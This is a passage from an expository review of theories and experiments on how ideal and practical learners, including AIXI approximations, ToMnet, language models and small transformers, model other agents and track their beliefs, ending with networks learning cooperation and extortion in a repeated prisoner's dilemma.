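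Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* partly for this purpose. In this theory, a hypothesis is the set of environments that fit a partial description, such as all those in which the seventh player heads for red nine times in ten, whatever else happens. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst environment of the set. If the partial description is correct, the agent's expected reward is at least that high, and it doesn't need to describe anything else.

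This caution suits an agent facing an enemy, but in other situations it can lose the agent points. Suppose one action earns 0.3 points because of something the agent knows about the seventh player, and another earns between 0 and 1 depending on what a stranger does. The agent takes the 0.3, even if most strangers are generous, unless another hypothesis describes strangers well enough to raise the worst case above 0.3.

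*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, handles uncertainty about mathematical facts that a learner hasn't worked out. For example, a learner may know an opponent's entire program but lack the time to run it, and so not know the opponent's next move. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which simple programs bet on them. The market prices serve as the probabilities, and the inductor keeps adjusting them so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

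A trader can bet on one opponent's moves and ignore all other statements. If the prices for those moves were wrong in a pattern the trader could keep exploiting, its profits would grow without limit, so the prices must eventually reflect the information the trader uses. The algorithm is computable but much too slow to use, and its guarantees don't specify how long this takes.

### Whether an approximation keeps the guarantees

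Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and a common defence is that we can approximate it, for example by limiting how long each program runs. Defenders also answer the worry about the choice of reference machine by pointing out that different universal priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that defenders can't give both answers, because two computable approximations may never come to agree. Sterkenburg discusses this dilemma.

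By the diagonal argument, each approximation fails to learn some computable sequence, which another may learn easily. So two observers using different approximations could watch the same player and disagree about the next move forever. This goes further than the disagreements between ideal learners, who could make the same predictions and still divide the world into different agents.

One reply is that an approximation is only a tool for estimating what the ideal prior implies, just as a rounded value of $\pi$ is a tool for calculating with $\pi$. The ideal would then remain the standard, and a learner should get closer to it as computers improve. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosophical view that norms of rationality can guide people who will never fully satisfy them. He doubts the reply because any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of reference machine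 and limits, so the advice to approximate the ideal doesn't rule out any of them. He also doubts it because every approximation lacks the one property that made the ideal attractive, its reliability on all computable sequences.

The comparison with $\pi$ also makes approximations of Solomonoff's predictions look better than they are, because their error is unknown, unlike that of a rounded value of $\pi$.

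We can also reply more modestly by giving up universality and requiring agreement only on a smaller class of sequences. Two learners that use the variant of the speed prior on different machines each make at most on the order of $\log n$ errors in the first $n$ symbols of any deterministic sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. They can therefore disagree about only a vanishing fraction of the symbols, provided the machines can simulate each other efficiently. This reply accepts Neth's point that agreement requires an assumption stronger than computability, but we can state and sometimes check the assumption that the other agents don't compute for longer than a given time bound.

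### A working approximation of AIXI

The best-known attempt to build something like AIXI is a program that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. Filan and colleagues list it among the practical uses of these ideas. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over *context trees*. A context tree uses the last few bits of the history, up to a fixed depth $D$, and keeps a separate estimate of the next bit's probability for each pattern it distinguishes. Trees with fewer branches get more weight. The context tree weighting algorithm averages over all the trees exactly in only about $D$ steps per bit, although the number of trees is enormous. The agent chooses its actions by *Monte Carlo* search. It samples many random continuations from the mixture and prefers actions that lead to high rewards.

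Its opponents were simple. In noughts and crosses the opponent moved at random. In rock-paper-scissors it repeated rock whenever it had just won with rock, and otherwise chose at random. A context tree can represent this second opponent exactly, because the opponent's next move depends only on the last round. The agent learned to exploit the bias. The best policy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then answer the next rock with paper. Wins and losses with scissors cancel out on average, and paper wins in a quarter of all rounds, so the average profit is 0.25 points per round.

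The trees can only describe an opponent as a table of reactions, like the devices in the experiments of Orseau and colleagues. In noughts and crosses, a deep enough tree could list a perfect player's reply to every position. In the ten-player game, almost every board is new, so a table would need far more entries than the record could fill. No tree can contain the 1,000-bit planner, so no tree can reuse it. The agent carries over only the average reaction to each local pattern from the first nine players to the tenth. It can't give the tenth player different goals while keeping the rest of the model, and it soon forgets who is playing, because the player sat down more than $D$ bits ago.

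Opponents that learn are also hard to predict, because each estimate in a tree averages over all previous visits to the same pattern. Suppose an opponent has played rock in 60% of 1,000 visits to a pattern and then drops to 20%. After another 100 visits, the estimate is still about 56%. A deeper tree can separate the old behaviour from the new if recent moves show that the opponent has changed, but a gradual change in frequencies may leave no clear sign within the last $D$ bits.

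A second copy of the agent is also outside the agent's hypotheses. The copy chooses actions using estimates built from the entire history and a search through possible futures, while a tree's predictions depend only on the last $D$ bits. When two copies play each other, each models the other as a table of probabilities indexed by recent bits, so neither has a grain of truth.

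## What trained neural networks do with several agents

Neural networks are more flexible than context trees, and some theorists regard today's large sequence models as practical approximations of Solomonoff induction. If they are right, a network that observes many similar agents might represent them with one shared model and a few settings for each agent, as the ideal learner does in the ten-player game.

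### Why training on many tasks resembles Bayesian prediction

The case for the analogy rests on how these networks learn. Training repeats three steps: draw a task $\tau$ with probability $\psi(\tau)$, let the task generate a sequence, and adjust the network's weights to reduce its log loss on that sequence. As Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review of work by their own group, exactly one predictor has the lowest expected loss. It is the mixture

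$$\xi(x)=\sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,p(x\mid\tau).$$

This is a Bayesian mixture like Solomonoff's, with tasks in place of programs and $\psi$ as the prior. At this optimum, the network behaves as if it used Bayes' rule, although nobody programmed the rule into it.

Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The best predictor gives heads a probability of 50% on the first toss. After one head, it gives $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$. When a network trained on these sequences reads new tosses, its weights stay fixed and only its internal activity changes. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Most of the computation needed to search for models happens during training, so each later prediction takes little computation.

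The argument needs three conditions:

- **Coverage.** The tasks that the network meets later must be among the training tasks. The theory guarantees nothing about a task with $\psi(\tau)=0$.
- **Capacity.** The network must be able to represent $\xi$.
- **Successful optimisation.** Training must find weights that do so.

On small problems, networks can come very close to the optimum. In one experiment that the review describes, networks trained on coin tosses matched the exact Bayesian predictions, and their internal states corresponded to running counts of heads and tails. Large language models fit the theory less well. Falck and colleagues tested them on data whose order carries no information. If a Bayesian predictor continues such a sequence with samples from its own predictions, its forecasts should stay the same on average, but the language models' forecasts drifted systematically.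 Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory describes only the optimum, which real networks don't reach.

Even a network at the optimum would differ from Solomonoff induction in two ways that matter for shared models. First, its prior is $\psi$, which weights tasks by how common they were in training rather than by the length of their programs. Second, the log loss depends only on the network's outputs, so a network with ten separate planners has the same loss as a network with one shared planner if they give the same probabilities. The universal prior would favour the shared planner by thousands of bits.

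The weights of a network can be far larger than the data it predicts. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only on text, compressed a set of images to 48% of their original size, against 62% for the PNG image format. But the study's data came to one gigabyte, and Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If we count the weights as part of the description, as Solomonoff induction counts code, Chinchilla does much worse than PNG. The log loss doesn't count the weights, so if a network does reuse one model for several agents, the log loss alone doesn't explain why. The cause might be the network's architecture, its limited size or the way training proceeds.

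### Training on the output of random programs

One way to give a network a preference for short programs is to build it into the training data. If random programs generate the training sequences, $\psi$ is a version of the universal prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, did this using a simple universal machine with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols. The team trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. The types included *transformers*, which underlie today's language models, and LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a memory.

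Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks had a lower loss than an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction. Nobody can compute the loss of Solomonoff induction itself, so the researchers took the program that generated each sequence, removed its useless instructions and calculated the bound from its prior probability. The true loss is below this bound by an unknown amount, because other programs print the same sequence. The networks therefore had a lower loss than encoding each sequence as its generating program would give, but we can't tell from this comparison how close they came to Solomonoff induction.

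Transformers trained on the random programs also became slightly more accurate on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. A separate test used sequences from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian predictions. The largest transformers and LSTMs trained on these sequences matched those predictions at the training length of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed badly, while the LSTMs did much better. Context tree weighting works at any length, so a network can match a Bayesian predictor throughout its training range without having learned the general rule.

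The random programs almost never contain agents. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that their machine could in principle produce a chess program but is extremely unlikely to. A particular 1,000-bit planner would come up about once in $2^{1000}$ samples, and each network trained on 64 million. The experiment therefore supports the analogy for simple patterns but can't show what networks do with several planners.

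Sampling some programs more often than others could help. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, like the biased coin flips mentioned earlier, such sampling still gives a universal predictor under mild conditions. When they used a different distribution, they got 137 times as many interesting programs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that human text, code and mathematics act like a biased sample of programs. Text contains far more agents than random programs do. But the theorem applies only if every program has a positive probability, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that human data don't cover the outputs of all programs.

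Their review also describes a network that learned to imitate a planner. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on positions from ten million chess games, using position values calculated by the chess engine Stockfish 16. The network played strongly without any explicit search, even in positions it had never seen, but with 270 million parameters it was still weaker than the engine. So a single pass through a network, with a fixed amount of computation, can predict much of what a planner does. The ideal learner doesn't need this shortcut because it has unlimited computation and can run the planner itself.

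### One network for a population of agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind built ToMnet, a network whose design closely matches the idea of a shared core with individual settings (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). It is named after *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what others want and believe. One part of ToMnet uses an agent's past behaviour to summarise its character in a short list of numbers. Another summarises what the agent has done in the current episode. A third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. The weights are the same for every agent and only the summaries differ. The researchers compare the weights to a prior over agents and the summaries to a posterior.

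Their first experiment used agents that moved at random on a grid, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. The smaller a population's parameter $\alpha$, the more each of its agents tended to stick to one action. If an agent has taken the same action in all $n$ past observations, the Bayesian probability that it does so again is $(n+\alpha)/(n+5\alpha)$.

| Population | No observations | One observation | Five observations of the same action |
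|---|---|---|---|
| Strong favourites ($\alpha=0.01$) | 20% | 96% | 99% |
| More varied agents ($\alpha=3$) | 20% | 25% | 40% |

ToMnet's predictions were close to these ideal values. When the researchers trained it on one population and tested it on another, its errors matched those of a Bayesian with the wrong prior. After training on a mixture of populations, it also inferred which kind of population an agent came from. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that in later experiments, where the agents had learned to act, ToMnet also predicted the behaviour of those with false beliefs about their surroundings.

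In these experiments, ToMnet was designed to use the same weights for every agent. The results show that such a network can predict a varied population well, but not that a network free to learn separate models would learn a shared one. The agents also acted alone, so ToMnet didn't have to track how they responded to each other. *ToMCAT* (2025) applies the same three-part design to agents that work in teams, and it also builds in the sharing.

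### How a language model keeps track of two characters

A language model has no component designed specifically to track characters' beliefs. To find out how models track them, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote simple stories with two characters for *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. For example, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her own container, and "unknown" when asked what she believes is in Bob's.

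They studied mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A transformer like this one processes text in layers and keeps a list of numbers for each word or punctuation mark, which every layer updates. The researchers found that the model answers in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. These marks have their effect in layers 20 to 34.
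2. It copies the marks of each character and container to the position of the matching drink. They are there in layers 33 to 38.
3. When it reads the question, it copies the marks for Carla and her container to the end of the text. It then looks for the drink stored with the same marks and retrieves that drink's own mark, "second".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses the mark "second" to find the word "coffee".

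The researchers call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. To test the account, they ran the model on two stories and copied numbers from the second run into the first. In the second story, Carla comes first and her drink is tea. When they copied the numbers at the end of the text after layer 56, the model's answer to the first story changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. By this point the numbers contained the drink itself. When they copied the numbers from layers 34 to 52 instead, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if those numbers meant "the first drink", which is beer in the first story.

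If the story adds that Carla can see what Bob does, the model uses another lookback to connect her beliefs to his actions. The researchers couldn't determine exactly what this lookback retrieves, because stories with only two characters leave several possibilities open. They found similar results in two other models, one smaller and one larger.

The model uses the same procedure for Bob and Carla, with different marks as inputs. Some of this sharing comes from the architecture. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so whatever it learns to do at one character's name is also available at the other's. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model shares the procedure because sharing gives a shorter description.

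The routine also does much less than a model of an agent would. It records who put what where, and Prakash and colleagues relate it to the way language models connect any object with its properties. None of the stories requires the language model to predict how a character would plan. In the ten-player game, the routine would correspond to a record of which colour each player likes, without the planner that turns a preference into moves.

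The study does not show how reliably language models track beliefs, because it analyzes only cases that the model answered correctly, 80 in all. Prakash and colleagues note that language models solve some theory-of-mind tasks, but that Ullman (2023), Shapira and colleagues (2024) and Sclar and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings. A routine that works on stories with a fixed pattern might fail on stories where it is less clear who knows what.

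Genewein and colleagues report a benchmark on which leading language models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but played badly. The models received up to a million tokens of expert play (a token is a word or part of a word), and more examples often didn't help. If a model used the same internal planner to explain the game and to play it, we would expect a model that explains the game well to play it well too. Newer models may well do better, but these results show that a correct description of a strategy isn't good evidence that the model has a planner it can reuse.

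### Separate beliefs about separate processes

Two experiments from 2026 use much smaller networks and artificial data, so researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would believe. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five random processes running side by side. Each process has states hidden from the network and produces one symbol per step. The researchers combined each step's five symbols into a single token, one of 432 possible tokens, and the data included no label showing that a token had five parts.

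To predict well, the network has to track which hidden state each process is probably in. A belief about a process with three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so two numbers describe it. Separate beliefs about five processes therefore take ten numbers. A joint belief, with a probability for each of the $3^5=243$ combinations of states, takes 242. If the processes are independent, the separate beliefs contain all the information in the joint one.

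Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's internal activity. Separate beliefs about each process would need 10, and a joint belief about all of them would need 135. The parts of the activity that tracked different processes were also nearly at right angles, so the network could change one belief with little effect on the rest. A larger network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

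Shai and colleagues then made separate beliefs less accurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. The network can't tell which tokens are random, and a random token carries no information about any of the five processes. This links the beliefs about the processes, because evidence that a token is genuine for one process is evidence that it is genuine for all. At every noise level, the networks still moved to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded to more dimensions to use the additional information.

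This is evidence that the networks are biased towards something simple, at least early in training. But a belief with fewer dimensions isn't the same as a shorter program. A short program can calculate all 243 joint probabilities by multiplying the five separate beliefs, and Solomonoff induction doesn't penalise the memory this takes. The bias might come from how training works, since patterns within a single process may be easier to learn first.

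Agents differ from these processes because they respond to each other. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose actions become each other's inputs. It proves that if an observer's beliefs about the agents start out independent, they stay independent when the observer sees everything the agents send each other. Each agent's next action depends only on its own hidden state and what it has received, so once the observer knows what an agent received, knowing the other agent's hidden state wouldn't help predict that action.

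The test of this was a version of the game of telephone, in which each agent passes its output to the next. Separate beliefs take 8 numbers per agent, while a joint belief about $N$ agents takes $9^N-1$. For five agents, that is 40 versus 59,048. With three, four and five agents, the number of dimensions the trained transformers used, by the same 95% measure, was within one of what separate beliefs require. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions by that measure.

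In a system of two agents, the researchers also replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to that of an ideal predictor with the altered belief. The network therefore uses its separate beliefs to make predictions, although the method didn't work for every process they tried.

Hiding one agent's actions makes the beliefs harder to separate. If we see only one side of a conversation, an odd reply may mean that the speaker's mood has changed or that the other person said something odd. In one set of processes, hiding either agent's actions increased the ideal belief from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the trained networks used 27 dimensions on average instead of 16.

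Both studies show that networks can keep separate beliefs about the parts of a system, but a learner needs separate beliefs whether or not it uses one model for all the parts. Ten players with the same planner still like different colours, so even a program with one planner has to store something separate for each player. The experiments measure where the network stores its beliefs, not whether the same weights update all of them. Researchers could test this by damaging the part of a network that updates its belief about one agent and checking whether the network's predictions about similar agents also get worse.

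The results also don't settle how many agents there are. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two streams of data can be described as the output of two agents responding to each other. They add that a process may have several such descriptions and that it is unknown which one a transformer will favour.

### Learning who the opponent is

The networks described so far only made predictions. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks to act in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Several of these researchers, including Meulemans, had also worked on the theory of universes and coupled priors. Each game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1.

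The networks played half their games against other learning networks and half against simple players with random habits. A simple player has one probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all five chosen uniformly at random. The networks are not told which kind of opponent they face, so they have to work it out during the game. An ideal learner facing a simple player could estimate these probabilities by counting. If the opponent has cooperated in 7 of the 8 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, the Bayesian probability that it will cooperate the next time this happens is $(7+1)/(8+2)=80\%$.

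The researchers tried two training methods. In one, the network learns directly which actions lead to more points. In the other, it learns to predict its own actions, its observations and its rewards, then simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts towards the actions that do better. With both methods, the networks learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect if the researchers told them who their opponent was or trained them only against another learning network.

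Weis and colleagues explain this in stages. Playing against many different opponents teaches a network to adapt during the game. Because the network adapts, an opponent can extort it by steering it towards cooperating while taking more than an equal share. When two networks use this strategy on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. In their experiments, a new network trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to extort it. Two extorting networks then moved towards cooperation when they trained against each other, though with the first training method some pairs later returned to defection.

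So one network with fixed weights can adapt to many different opponents without the separate parts built into ToMnet. However, the evidence comes from the networks' behaviour, and a network could respond well to the simple players by keeping a few counts. Those players also share no planner that a network could discover, because their habits are independent random numbers. The network's expectations about new opponents come from the distribution of opponents in training, so the experiment doesn't test whether a preference for short descriptions leads to shared models.

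Shared parts between a network's model of itself and its model of the opponent, as under a coupled prior, probably don't explain why the networks cooperate. The second training method could produce such sharing, because one network predicts both its own actions and what it will observe. But networks trained with the first method also learn to cooperate, although they don't predict their opponents' actions. And networks defected when told that they faced another learner, although this information should make it easier to treat their own choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice.
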